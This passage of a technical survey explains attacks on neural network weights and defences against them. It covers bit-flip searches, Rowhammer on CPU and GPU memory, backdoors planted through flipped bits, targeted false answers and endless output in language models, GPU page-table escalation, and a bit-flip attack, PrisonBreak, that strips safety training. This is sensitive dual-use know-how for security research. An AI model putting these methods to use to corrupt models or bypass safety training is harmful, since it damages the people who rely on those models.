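# Defending neural networks against sparse, continuous and structured attacks on their weights

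## What weight corruption is and how its three kinds are defined

Weight corruption is any unwanted change to the stored numbers that a trained neural network uses to compute its answers. Faulty hardware can cause it by accident. A parameter attack is weight corruption that someone causes on purpose to make the network misbehave on later inputs.

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", through a long series of multiplications and additions. The work happens in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies them by numbers of its own, adds up the products and passes the results on. Those multipliers are the weights. Yu, Wang and Gao (2022), in *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, write one layer as

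x_l = ReLU(W_l · x_(l−1) + b_l)

where x_(l−1) is the incoming list, W_l is the layer's table of weights, b_l is a short list of added constants called biases, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Weights and biases together make up the network's parameters, and researchers often say "weights" for the lot. A small image classifier may have under 100,000 of them. The language model Llama-3.2-3B has 3.2 billion.

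Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights across the image. Each output channel has its own block of weights and maps where some feature, such as a vertical edge, appears in the image. A layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 × 3 grids has 36,864 weights, 576 for each output channel. An attacker who changes all 576 weights of one channel damages the map of that feature across the whole image.

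Training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. Each weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Training repeatedly changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Anyone with a copy of the weights and some sample data can compute the same gradients and change the weights in the direction that raises the loss.

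### How a computer stores a weight

Training usually produces floating-point weights. The 32-bit format, FP32, has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits, and its value is ±1.m × 2^(E−127), where E is the exponent field read as a whole number and m is the mantissa bits. A weight of 0.5 has E = 126. Flipping its highest exponent bit changes E to 254 and the weight to about 1.7 × 10^38, while flipping its lowest mantissa bit changes the weight by about 6 × 10^−8. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same point with a weight of 1.5 and gives 3.1 × 10^38 for the high flip. That example is slightly off, because E goes from 127 to 255, which the standard reserves, and the result is "not a number". This is no better for the network, since "not a number" spreads through every sum it enters.

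Smaller number formats save memory and time. *TFL* (2026), a study of bit flips in language models, lists FP32, two 16-bit floating-point formats and 8-bit integers (INT8) as the common choices for deployment. Quantisation converts weights to small integers. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the weight as s × (z − z₀), where z is the stored integer, s is a scale factor and z₀ is a zero point, often 0. When z₀ is 0, the software gets z by dividing the weight by s, rounding, and clipping the result to the range −128 to 127. In *Quantization Range Estimation for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), the usual choice of s is the largest absolute weight divided by 127.

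Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 1.27, so that s = 0.01. A weight of 0.80 is then stored as the integer 80. The top bit of a signed 8-bit integer counts for −128, so flipping it turns 80 into −48 and the weight into −0.48. This change of 1.28 is the largest that a single flip can cause in that weight. Quantisation limits how much one flipped bit can change a weight, whereas FP32 has almost no such limit.

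The ceiling does not cover biases or scales. Quantised image networks commonly keep their biases as 32-bit integers, and flipping bit k of such a bias moves it by s × 2^k, which is very large for the high bits. Abumandour and colleagues found that bit flips did the most damage in these remaining high-precision numbers. A whole table of weights, a channel or a small block shares one scale, and changing that scale multiplies every weight in the group. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which can compute directly with 4-bit weights, each block of 16 weights shares one scale, so altering that number alters all 16 weights, as Chen, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gradient-Guided Hardware-Native MIXFP4*.

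### Attacks on inputs and attacks on weights

The better-known way to fool a network is to change its input and leave its weights alone. The attacker takes an input x that the network classifies correctly and adds a small change δ, so that the network mislabels x + δ. A limit such as ‖δ‖ ≤ ε keeps the change small, where ‖δ‖ is some measure of its size. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) gives the standard definitions. The attacker has to get the altered input to the network, and an operator can sometimes weaken the attack by cleaning inputs first.

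A parameter attack adds the perturbation δ to the weights, so the network computes with w + δ instead of w on every later input, including those from users who have no connection to the attacker. Filtering inputs does not help, because the inputs are ordinary. Duan, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks*, treat the persistence of the corruption as the main difference between parameter attacks and input attacks.

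Much of the mathematics carries over. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) proves that a weight change δ cannot change the network's chosen label if the Euclidean length of δ is below γ / (√2 · L), where γ is the margin by which that label's score leads the runner-up's and L bounds how fast the scores can change as the weights change. The guarantee covers one input at a time, and an attacker who wants errors on only a few inputs can look for those with small margins.

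### Three shapes of change

Duan and colleagues sort parameter attacks into three kinds by the shape of δ. Two of the kinds are defined using a measure of size, and the attack budget is the limit on that measure.

A sparse attack may change only a few weights, but by any amount. Its size is the L0 count, ‖δ‖₀, the number of nonzero entries in the weight change δ. Papers on bit flips often count flipped bits instead. The two counts are close for ordinary weights, where 50 flipped bits change at most 50 weights, but a single flip in a scale shared by many weights can change all of them.

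A continuous attack may change every weight, but only slightly. The limit on the change δ can apply to its L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), which is its straight-line length, or to its L∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, which is the largest change to any single weight.

A structured attack changes weights in a pattern across a related group, which can be a channel, a layer, or a low-rank direction. A low-rank change is generated from a few short lists of numbers. In the simplest case there are two lists, u and v, and the weight in row i and column j changes by uᵢ × vⱼ. Two lists of 1,000 numbers therefore determine the changes to all million weights in a 1,000 × 1,000 table.

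Take six weights, the first three belonging to channel A and the last three to channel B, stored as 8-bit integers with a scale of 0.01:

w = (0.50, −0.30, 0.80, 0.10, −0.60, 0.20)

The sparse change flips the top bit of the third weight. The continuous change moves each weight by 0.02, up or down. The structured change multiplies every weight in channel B by 1.5.

| Change | Weights afterwards | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
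| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse | (0.50, −0.30, **−0.48**, 0.10, −0.60, 0.20) | 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Continuous | (**0.52, −0.32, 0.78, 0.12, −0.62, 0.22**) | 6 | 0.049 | 0.02 |
| Structured | (0.50, −0.30, 0.80, **0.15, −0.90, 0.30**) | 3 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

A limit of one changed weight allows only the sparse change, and a limit of 0.02 on the L∞ norm allows only the continuous one. The structured change in this example breaks both limits, but other structured changes can meet a sparse or continuous limit, because pattern and size are separate properties. Changing the 576 weights of a single channel in a network of 11 million is a sparse attack under any limit above 576, and a low-rank change can be small enough to meet an L∞ limit. The sparse and continuous limits can also apply together. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) fixes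 the size of the change and caps the number of weights it touches. The three kinds therefore overlap, and knowing that an attack is structured gives a defender little indication of how large the change will be.

### Estimating the damage

Checking every possible change by running the network would take far too long. Attackers and defenders both rely on a shortcut, the first-order estimate. If gᵢ is the gradient for weight i, then

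change in loss ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + g₃δ₃ + …

with one term for every weight. Give the six weights the gradients (0.2, −0.1, −0.4, 0.3, −0.5, 0.1). The sparse change has a single nonzero term, (−0.4) × (−1.28), so the estimate is a rise of 0.512. In the continuous change every weight moves in the direction that raises the loss, and the terms add up to 0.02 × 1.6 = 0.032. The structured change comes to 0.175.

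The continuous figure is small because it sums over only six weights. In a whole network the sum has millions of terms, and even tiny terms make a large total if they have the same sign. When Sun and colleagues shifted every weight of an image classifier by 0.001 in directions chosen from the gradient, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 22.2%. Shifts of the same size in random directions left accuracy within 0.1 points of its original value, because the helpful and harmful terms nearly cancelled. Random noise is therefore a poor approximation of an attack.

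The estimate fails for large changes because it treats the loss as a straight slope, while real loss surfaces curve. The next term in the expansion is ½ × H × δ² for a single weight, where H is the curvature, and changing several weights at once adds cross terms. Curvature differs greatly from weight to weight. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that nudging a handful of unusually influential weights in language models by 0.0001 changed the loss 3 to 72 times as much as nudging random ones. Sun and colleagues prove that the gradient finds a change close to the worst one as the budget shrinks towards zero, but the proof assumes that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) near the trained weights, which may not be true of a real network.

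In work unrelated to attacks, Chen and colleagues directly measured how gradient predictions become less accurate as more weights change. They switched the number format of blocks of 1,024 weights in the language model Mistral-7B, choosing the blocks where the gradient predicted the largest drop in loss. With 10 to 100 blocks, the loss fell by 73% to 90% of the predicted amount. This dropped to 51% with 1,000 blocks and 18% with 10,000. From about 30,000 blocks, under half a percent of the total, the loss rose instead. Each gradient is computed with every other weight held fixed, so the errors compound as more blocks change.

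Setting a weight to zero is a large change too, and here the estimate can get the sign wrong. The predicted rise in loss is −wᵢgᵢ. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) uses the same quantity to rank weights. Zeroing about 1,500 of a language model's 3 billion weights brought its scores on most tests close to zero, whether the weights removed were the highest-ranked or the lowest. By the estimate, removing the lowest-ranked weights should have reduced the loss. The gradient still works well for finding sensitive weights, but it is unreliable for predicting how much harm a flipped high bit will do, so the 0.512 above is the least reliable of the three figures.

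### When the tampering happens

At-rest tampering changes the model file before a program loads it. Models pass through shared repositories, cloud storage and automated delivery systems, and someone with write access at any of these points can alter the file. Every machine that later downloads the file gets the altered version.

Run-time tampering changes the copy of the weights in memory after loading. The usual method is Rowhammer, in which a program repeatedly accesses some rows of a memory chip until bits flip in neighbouring rows. The program needs no special privileges, but it must run on the same machine, which shared cloud servers can allow. Graphics memory is also vulnerable. University of Toronto researchers used this method to cut a machine-learning system's accuracy from 80% to 0%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GPU Rowhammer Attack Enables Privilege Escalation and Full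 System Compromise*. Nvidia had advised switching on error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to catch accidental errors, but Amir (2026) reported in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* that a newer attack, GPUThor, undercuts that advice.

Reloading the weights from the stored file undoes run-time tampering but does not help if that file was already corrupted. A check that runs only at loading can catch a corrupted file but will miss a bit that flips later. Duan and colleagues limit their defence, ParDef, to at-rest tampering for this reason.

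### What attackers want

The crudest goal is collapse, in which the attacker drives accuracy down to chance, the level a program reaches by always guessing the most common label. Collapse does great harm, but an operator who watches the outputs will notice it quickly.

Other attackers want the model to give wrong answers on particular inputs and behave normally on the rest. In *TFL*, the attacker tries to make a language model give specified false answers to selected prompts, typically by flipping fewer than 50 bits. Lin and colleagues describe a less obvious harm, in which the model's answers stay mostly sensible but run to as much as 87 times their normal length, and the customer pays for the extra words.

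A backdoor makes the network misbehave only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. In *ROBBIN*, Fei (2026) reports using Rowhammer to plant backdoors that worked on close to 90% of triggered images while accuracy on normal ones stayed above 83%. Papers on backdoors call the first figure the attack success rate. Duan and colleagues use the same phrase for the share of inputs that the network classified correctly before the attack but misclassifies after it, with no trigger involved, so the two percentages are not comparable.

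Hidden loss of robustness is the hardest goal to spot, because an owner who tests the altered network only on ordinary images would see nothing wrong. Yu and colleagues set three conditions for it: the change to the weights is small, accuracy on ordinary inputs stays almost the same, and the network becomes much easier to fool with slightly altered inputs. They score an attack as γ₁ × (1 − γ₂), where γ₁ is the fraction of accuracy that survives and γ₂ is the fraction of robustness that survives. An attack that keeps 98% of the accuracy and 10% of the robustness scores 0.98 × 0.90, or about 0.88, and a perfect attack scores 1. They also prove, under certain assumptions, that the weights of any deep enough network can be changed in this way so that accuracy stays exactly the same and robustness falls below any level the attacker chooses.

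## Sparse attacks that change a few bits

Most bit flips do a network no noticeable harm. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) flipped the signs of randomly chosen weights in 48 image classifiers, and many of the networks kept their accuracy through as many as 100,000 flips. They also removed nearly all the accuracy of a standard classifier with two well-chosen flips. Most of the work in a sparse attack is finding the few bits that do serious damage.

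### How far one flip moves a weight

The damage from a flip depends on the number format and on the position of the bit.

| Format | Weight before | Bit flipped | Weight after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FP32 | 0.5 | top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| FP16 | 0.5 | top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| FP32 or FP16 | 0.5 | sign bit | −0.5 |
| FP16 | 0.5 | lowest mantissa bit | 0.500488 |
| INT8, scale 0.01 | 0.05 | top bit | −1.23 |
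| INT8, scale 0.01 | 0.05 | lowest bit | 0.04 |

The top exponent bit of an FP32 number adds 128 to the exponent. It is always off in a weight smaller than 1, so turning it on multiplies the weight by 2^128. FP16, a 16-bit format, has a shorter exponent whose top bit adds 16, so the same flip multiplies the weight by 65,536, which is still enough to make its term far larger than every other number in the sum.

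An 8-bit weight uses two's complement, in which the value is s × (−128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + … + b₀), where s is the scale and each b is a bit. The integer 5 is 00000101, and flipping its top bit adds −128 to give −123. At a scale of 0.01, this changes the weight from 0.05 to −1.23. No weight at this scale can exceed 1.28 in magnitude, so one flip turns a nearly irrelevant weight into one of the largest in its layer. Flipping the top bit moves every 8-bit weight at this scale by 1.28, whereas flipping the sign of a floating-point weight w moves it by 2|w|, which matters only if w was already large.

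### Searching for the worst bit

An 8-bit network with 11 million weights has 88 million bits, and testing each flip separately would require running the network 88 million times. In 2019 Rakin, He and Fan published a faster method, the progressive bit search. It ranks bits by gradient, flips the most promising one, measures the loss again and repeats from the altered network until accuracy collapses.

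The six example weights (0.50, −0.30, 0.80, 0.10, −0.60, 0.20), with the same scale of 0.01 and the same gradients (0.2, −0.1, −0.4, 0.3, −0.5, 0.1), give the attacker 48 bits to choose from. The fifth weight has the largest gradient in magnitude, and the loss rises as that weight falls. Because the weight is negative, its top bit is already on, and flipping it would raise the weight by 1.28 and lower the loss. The best flip in that weight is the second-highest bit, which lowers it by 0.64 for an estimated rise in loss of 0.32. The third weight has a smaller gradient, −0.4, but flipping its top bit gives the larger estimated rise of 0.512 worked out earlier, so the search flips that bit first. It then recomputes every gradient, because the flip has changed them all. Measuring the real loss after each flip also corrects errors in the first-order estimate, which is unreliable for jumps this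 large.

In a comparison by Galil and colleagues, the search needed five bit flips to remove 99.7% of the accuracy of an 8-bit copy of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Abumandour and colleagues point out that each ranking uses gradients at the model's true weights, so the attacker needs an exact copy of the model and some sample inputs. Anyone can download the copy if the model's owner has published the weights.

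ProFlip, a 2021 method, uses the same kind of search to plant a backdoor that makes the network assign the attacker's chosen label to images that contain a trigger. Roy, Wang and colleagues report in *ROBBIN* that it needs 12 bit flips on ResNet-20, a small classifier trained on the ten-class image set CIFAR-10. An earlier attack called TBT needed 84. Both counts assume that the attacker can flip any bit, which real memory chips do not allow.

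### An attack that needs no data

Galil and colleagues' attack, Deep Neural Lesion, flips the signs of the largest weights in a network's first ten layers. It chooses them by reading the weights, without running the network or using sample inputs, gradients or repeated search.

The justification comes from the curvature term in the estimate of the loss. Training stops near a point where the gradients are close to zero, so the first-order term predicts almost no change and the next term, ½ × H × δ², dominates. A sign flip changes a weight w by −2w. The predicted rise in loss is therefore

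½ × H × (2w)² = 2Hw²

If the curvature H is about the same for every weight in a layer, attacking the largest weights does the most harm. Attacking a weight of 0.8 does 16 times as much damage as attacking one of 0.2, and the attacker can read both values from the file. Equal curvature is a rough assumption, but Galil and colleagues consider it a useful approximation, mainly for early convolutional layers. They support it more with experiments than with proof.

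The choice to attack only early layers was also based on experiments. ShuffleNetV2, a compact image classifier, has its largest weights near the end. Flipping the largest weight in the whole network removed 0.13% of its accuracy, while flipping the largest weight in the first ten layers removed 93.9%. This is probably because early layers detect edges and textures, and every later layer works from their output.

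For image networks, another rule allows only one flip in each small grid of weights. An edge detector typically has positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other. Suppose two of its weights are 2 and −2, and the pixels under them both have the value 0.5, as neighbouring pixels often do. Flipping the sign of the first weight changes the output by −2 and flipping the sign of the second changes it by +2, so the two flips cancel. Spreading the flips across grids avoids this.

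Flipping two sign bits removed 99.8% of ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes. The number of flips needed depends on the set-up. In the comparison on 8-bit models, the data-free attack needed eight flips to remove 99.7%, more than the 2019 search did. A variant that makes one forward and one backward pass on random noise removed 99.4% with one flip. Ten flips removed more than 60% of the accuracy of 43 of the 48 ImageNet models, and larger models were no safer than small ones. Because so few weights cause the damage, protecting only their sign bits is a plausible defence.

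Galil and colleagues also tried the attack on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a language model with a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer has 128 sub-networks called experts, and a component called the router picks eight of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Two sign flips, in two different experts, reduced the model's score on 50 mathematics questions from 78% to 0% and made it repeat the same stock sentence. After 27 random sign flips, the model still scored 70%. The effect of the two flips is surprising because most tokens never pass through either expert. The researchers suggest that a few corrupted tokens are enough because the model uses earlier tokens when processing later ones.

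The smaller Qwen3-4B held up better against the data-free version. Thirty flips in its first five blocks of layers barely affected it, and the attack needed 14 flips chosen from the whole model to bring it to 0%. The rule about early layers does not hold for every language model, and an attacker who cannot test the result would not know whether to target the early layers or the whole model. An attacker can be less careful with exponent bits, since one targeted exponent flip brought each of the three language models in the study to 0%.

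### Language models under attack

Earlier work had suggested that language models tolerate bit flips fairly well. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) describes a study in which sign flips chosen by gradient did the models no obvious harm. The two-flip result suggests that the study flipped the wrong bits. Guo and colleagues went further and looked for a single bit flip that would do enough damage.

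They added a constraint that makes the attack harder to notice. A flipped weight must stay between the smallest and largest weights already in its layer, so a scan for absurd values would find nothing, and the program does not crash on "not a number". Within that limit they score each weight as

|gradient| × largest change that one flip can cause

For a weight of 0.5 in a layer that runs from −1 to 1, flipping the top exponent bit would give 32,768, which is out of bounds. The largest change allowed is the sign flip, which changes the weight by 1. Computing this score for every weight in a large model would take too long, so the search sorts the weights in each layer by gradient and stops when the gradient times the layer's full range falls below the hundredth-best score found so far. For the 14.8-billion-weight model Qwen3-14B, this left 15,569 scores to compute. The attacker then tries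 the 100 best candidates one at a time on real questions.

Flipping one bit in each of the seven models in 16-bit format cut their accuracy to 0%, both on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and on a test of judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. Qwen3-14B, for example, fell from 77% to zero on MMLU. Guessing would score 25% on the exam and 50% on the other test, so zero probably means that the model had stopped giving answers in a usable form. In each case, the search found between 7 and 62 bits that were each enough on their own. The figures come from the best of three runs on 100 test questions, so they show what an attacker can achieve with some luck, but Qwen3-14B's fall is far too big to be sampling noise.

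Eight-bit weights gave some protection. When the attack could change only those weights, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 cases, and Gemma3-12B needed five to seven. But quantisation software usually leaves biases and a few other short lists of numbers in floating point, and once the attacker could change these as well, a single flip worked in every case. This fits the finding of Abumandour and colleagues that the remaining high-precision numbers are the weakest point of a quantised model.

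#### Wrong answers to chosen questions

An attack is easy to notice if it makes the model collapse. *TFL*, from the same research group, tries to change a model's answers to two questions, about the first US president and the highest mountain in the world, without affecting anything else. The search scores each candidate flip on how much more likely it makes the false answer and on how much it harms performance on unrelated questions. The attack changes only the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token.

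Between 3 and 14 bit flips were enough on three models. After four flips, the 8-bit version of Qwen3-8B gave both false answers and still solved 81% of a set of school mathematics problems. Restricting the search to the last layer was important for Llama-3.1-8B. When the search covered the whole model, it needed only four flips, but the model's score on the mathematics problems fell to zero.

The side effects are harder to judge, because the main comparison gives no scores from before the attack. The researchers also ran PrisonBreak, an attack meant to make a model ignore its safety training, on the same models. The 8-bit models answered 61% to 71% of a set of trivia questions correctly after PrisonBreak, but only 36% to 52% after the targeted attack. The untouched models probably scored at least as well as they did after PrisonBreak, so the targeted flips seem to have damaged factual recall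 in general. Plausible lies also took far fewer flips than absurd ones. Making Qwen3-8B name William Henry Harrison, a real president, and Mount Chimborazo, a real mountain, took four flips in 16-bit format, while two invented answers took 32.

#### Answers that never end

A language model stops writing when it produces an end-of-sequence token. At each step it scores every possible token by multiplying its internal state by that token's row of weights. *BitHydra* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) flips bits only in the row for the end-of-sequence token, so that its score stays low and the model keeps writing.

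Changing the end-of-sequence row leaves every other token's score the same. For any two of these tokens i and j, the probability of i relative to j is e^(score of i − score of j), so this ratio is also unchanged at any given step. The text as a whole still isn't normal, because the model has to keep writing past the point where a sensible answer would have ended.

Yan and colleagues flipped one to four bits in each of ten models, after which 90% to 100% of responses to test prompts reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. Llama-3-8B's responses averaged 260 tokens before the attack, and a single flip made its responses to all 100 prompts reach the limit. The researchers chose that flip using only four sample prompts, which had little in common with the test prompts.

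The Groundhog attack of Lin and colleagues has the same effect but targets the router of a mixture-of-experts model. They found that certain experts are active far more often when the model is about to stop, and they flip three bits per expert in the router's weights so that the router seldom picks those experts. The search is fast because they run the model once, save the router's inputs, and then test each bit by redoing only the router's arithmetic, which takes about 16 seconds per expert.

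Six bit flips in Phi-3.5-MoE lengthened its answers by 42% to 526%, depending on the task, and lowered its scores on two classification tests by three to six points. The largest increases were in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, whose answers to classification questions grew several hundredfold, well past the 87-fold maximum the researchers quote. Those answers were no longer useful, because the model's accuracy at judging sentiment fell from 92% to 2% with 18 flips, and its text became gibberish with 120. The paper's headline increase of 5,912% comes from switching experts off by hand, and the researchers did not flip any bits in real hardware.

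### Getting the flips into real memory

All the flip counts so far assume that the attacker can flip any bit. This assumption is realistic for someone who can edit the model file, but an attacker who relies on Rowhammer can flip only the weak cells on a particular chip. Many of these cells flip in only one direction. A cell that flips only from 1 to 0 can change the top bit of an 8-bit weight only if the weight is negative.

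Attackers get round this by first mapping the weak cells and then getting the operating system to load the part of the model they want to change into those cells. The machine used for *TFL* had 8 gigabytes of DDR3, an older type of main memory, with about 5.5 million flippable bits, or roughly one in 12,500. The operating system manages memory in pages of 4 kilobytes, or 32,768 bits. If the weak cells are spread evenly, about 80 pages will have a cell at any given position that flips in the direction the attacker wants. But the average page has between two and three weak cells, so hammering a page to flip one bit may flip others too.

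Roy and colleagues measured how much those extra flips matter by comparing attacks on VGG-16, an image classifier whose FP32 version has 93.3% accuracy. They used three memory modules from different manufacturers, all of the newer DDR4 type. One of the attacks, OneFlip, plants a backdoor that in theory needs only one flipped bit.

| Memory module | Pages with weak cells | Accuracy on normal images after OneFlip | Triggered images given the attacker's label |
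| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (SK Hynix) | 7.1% | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| B (Micron) | 36.7% | 52.5% | 85.6% |
| C (Samsung) | 60.9% | 66.7% | 70.1% |

An owner would easily notice a drop of 18 to 41 points on normal images. The extra flips cause this drop, because a single flip in an exponent can ruin an FP32 network. Roy and colleagues start their own attack, ROBBIN, from the map of weak cells instead of an ideal list of bits. For each page of the model, ROBBIN tries 20 promising locations in memory, applies every flip that hammering would cause there, and keeps the location that best strengthens the backdoor without lowering normal accuracy too much. On all three modules, normal accuracy stayed above 85% and the backdoor worked on more than 90% of triggered images.

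However, ROBBIN needs many more flips. On 8-bit ResNet-20, it flipped 70 to 86 bits, compared with ProFlip's published count of 12, and on 8-bit VGG-16 it flipped 201 to 434. A defender who plans for a dozen flips based on published counts may be underestimating how many bits a real attack flips in memory.

ROBBIN's success rate also needs correcting because its trigger patch fools the network on some images even when the weights are intact. On module B, the patch alone fooled the 8-bit ResNet-20 on 62% of images and the FP32 version on 49%. With the bit flips, these rates rose to 95% and 90%, so the altered weights account for 33 and 41 percentage points of the total.

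### From a few flips to free access

Large models mostly run on graphics cards, which looked safer at first. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to show Rowhammer flips on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000. They found eight flips across four memory banks (sections of a memory chip) after testing each bank for about 30 hours. They found none on two other Nvidia cards, the A100 and the RTX 3080.

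The researchers tested four of the eight flips on five ImageNet classifiers with FP16 weights, shifting the model in memory so that the weak cell landed on a different weight in each of 50 attempts. Two of the cells lined up with the top exponent bit, and the best attempt with either cell cut average accuracy from 71% to below 0.1%. Eight random attempts were typically enough, so the attack needed no careful search. The other two cells lined up with mantissa bits and changed average accuracy by at most 0.02 points. None of the cells could reach the top exponent bit of an FP32 weight.

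In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues attacked the same kind of card by hammering the rows on both sides of a target row, and many banks in parallel. This produced an average of 129 flips per bank, which is 64 times the earlier rate by their count and 34 times by that of *GPUThor* (2026). *GPUThor* also concludes that error-correcting memory was enough to stop attacks at these rates. Nearly all the A6000 cards tested in *GDDRHammer* were vulnerable with error correction off, the default setting, so the earlier result of eight flips on a single card had understated the problem.

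An attacker who can flip more bits can also target a graphics card's page tables, which are more valuable than weights because they record which part of the card's memory each program may use. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) work out when and where the card creates new page tables and flip bits in them, so that a corrupted entry points to memory the attacker's program should not be able to reach. A program without special privileges can then read and write any part of the card's memory, as Saileshwar explained in a post quoted by The Hacker News (2026). Hu and colleagues also gained this access by corrupting page tables, and extended it to the host computer's main memory.

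An attacker with that access can use ordinary write instructions, instead of bit flips, to set any number of weights to any values, or to shift every weight in the model by a tiny amount. Only attackers who have to hammer the weights themselves are limited to changing a few bits.

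## Continuous attacks that shift many weights slightly

An attacker who can write to every weight needs to change each one only slightly, as long as each moves in the harmful direction given by the gradient.

### The worst small change

The first-order estimate of the rise in loss is g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, with one term for each weight. Under an L∞ limit of ε, every weight may move by up to ε regardless of what the others do, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. The largest possible value of gᵢδᵢ is ε|gᵢ|. The attacker reaches it by raising the weight if its gradient is positive and lowering it if the gradient is negative. Adding up the terms gives

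largest rise in loss ≈ ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + |g₃| + …)

Under an L2 limit the weights share one budget, and moving one weight further leaves less for the rest. If g and δ are arrows in a space with one dimension per weight, the sum equals ‖g‖₂ × ‖δ‖₂ × cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. The cosine is at most 1, which happens when δ points the same way as g, so

largest rise in loss ≈ ε × ‖g‖₂

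Under an L2 limit, each weight moves in proportion to its gradient. For the six example weights, with gradients (0.2, −0.1, −0.4, 0.3, −0.5, 0.1), the absolute values of the gradients sum to 1.6 and the gradient's L2 norm is 0.748. The L2 limit below equals the L2 norm of the L∞ change, so that the two attacks are comparable.

| Limit | Worst change | Estimated rise in loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L∞ of 0.02 | (0.02, −0.02, −0.02, 0.02, −0.02, 0.02) | 0.032 |
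| L2 of 0.049 | (0.013, −0.007, −0.026, 0.020, −0.033, 0.007) | 0.037 |

The numbers are very different in a whole network. Suppose 11 million weights have an average absolute gradient of 0.0001. The absolute gradients add up to 1,100, so shifting every weight by 0.001 raises the loss by about 1.1. This is a lot of damage, since a classifier that guesses at random among ten classes has a loss of about 2.3. The same shift has an L2 length of 0.001 × √11,000,000, or about 3.3, so the attack fits both an L∞ limit of 0.001 and an L2 limit of 3.3.

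These formulas are approximate because real loss surfaces curve. In *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness*, Alizadeh, Behboodi and colleagues (2020) shifted the weights of a small image classifier by amounts typical of rounding to 4 bits. The first-order prediction correlated strongly with the actual rise in loss. Including curvature would improve the estimate, but finding the worst change under an L∞ limit would then be NP-hard, so no known method would stay fast as the number of weights grows.

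### Measuring how vulnerable a network is

Sun and colleagues measure a network's vulnerability by the largest rise in loss that any change to its weights within a given limit can cause. They estimate this rise from a single gradient computation, using the formulas above. If the limit also caps the number of weights that may change, they change only the weights with the largest gradients.

Trying random changes is a poor way to estimate the worst-case effect. When a network has millions of weights, a random change to them is almost always nearly perpendicular to the gradient. Sun and colleagues derive the exact distribution of the ratio between a random change's first-order effect and the worst one under an L2 limit. On average the ratio is about 0.8/√k for k weights, which is 0.02% for 11 million weights. Running more trials barely helps, because ratios far above the average are extremely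 rare.

Their experiments on ResNet-34, an image classifier with 72.5% accuracy on ImageNet, are consistent with this. Every weight moved up or down by the same amount.

| Shift to every weight | Accuracy, random directions | Accuracy, directions from the gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | about 72.5% | 62.2% |
| 0.001 | about 72.5% | 22.2% |
| 0.01 | 30.3% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Random shifts had to be about ten times larger than shifts chosen using the gradient to do comparable harm. Random shifts of 0.01 lowered a translation model's quality score of 35 by only half a point, while gradient-chosen shifts of the same size reduced it almost to zero.

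Sun and colleagues also looked for the most fragile parts of each network, this time letting only ten weights change but by larger amounts. The normalisation layers were the most fragile. These layers rescale and shift the numbers that pass between other layers, often with one pair of parameters per channel, so a small error in one parameter affects the whole channel. Convolutional layers were more fragile than fully connected ones, probably because the network applies each of their weights at many positions in the image.

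Random noise can still damage behaviour that accuracy tests do not cover. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) reports that weight noise and quantisation each made the safety training of the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct easier to bypass.

### An attack that leaves accuracy alone

The adversarial parameter attack of Yu and colleagues aims to cause the hidden loss of robustness described earlier, in which a small change to the weights leaves ordinary accuracy almost intact but makes the network easy to fool. Attacks that raise the loss, by contrast, make a network visibly worse. The usual measure of robustness is adversarial accuracy, the share of images that the network still labels correctly when someone has altered each one, within a limit, to fool it.

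#### How it works

The attack starts from a trained network and 500 images that the network labels correctly. For each image, it searches for a slightly altered version that raises the network's loss as much as possible. This gives two losses, an ordinary loss on the clean images and an adversarial loss on the altered ones.

The search for new weights has two phases. The pre-training phase only pushes the adversarial loss up, which makes the network easy to fool but can also damage its ordinary accuracy. The main phase then minimises

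(ordinary loss) / (adversarial loss)

Lowering the top of this fraction repairs accuracy on clean images, while keeping the bottom high preserves the weakness.

After every update, a projection step enforces the limit on how much the weights can change. In the experiments, each weight can move by at most a fixed percentage of its original value. With a 10% limit, a weight that started at 0.50 must stay between 0.45 and 0.55, so if an update takes it to 0.57, the projection sets it to 0.55.

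#### What it did to two networks

Yu and colleagues tested the attack on two image classifiers, VGG19 and ResNet56, using CIFAR-10. Both had gone through adversarial training, in which a network learns from altered images so that it resists them. For VGG19, the results with random and deliberate changes were:

| Limit on each weight | Accuracy, random | Adversarial accuracy, random | Accuracy, attack | Adversarial accuracy, attack |
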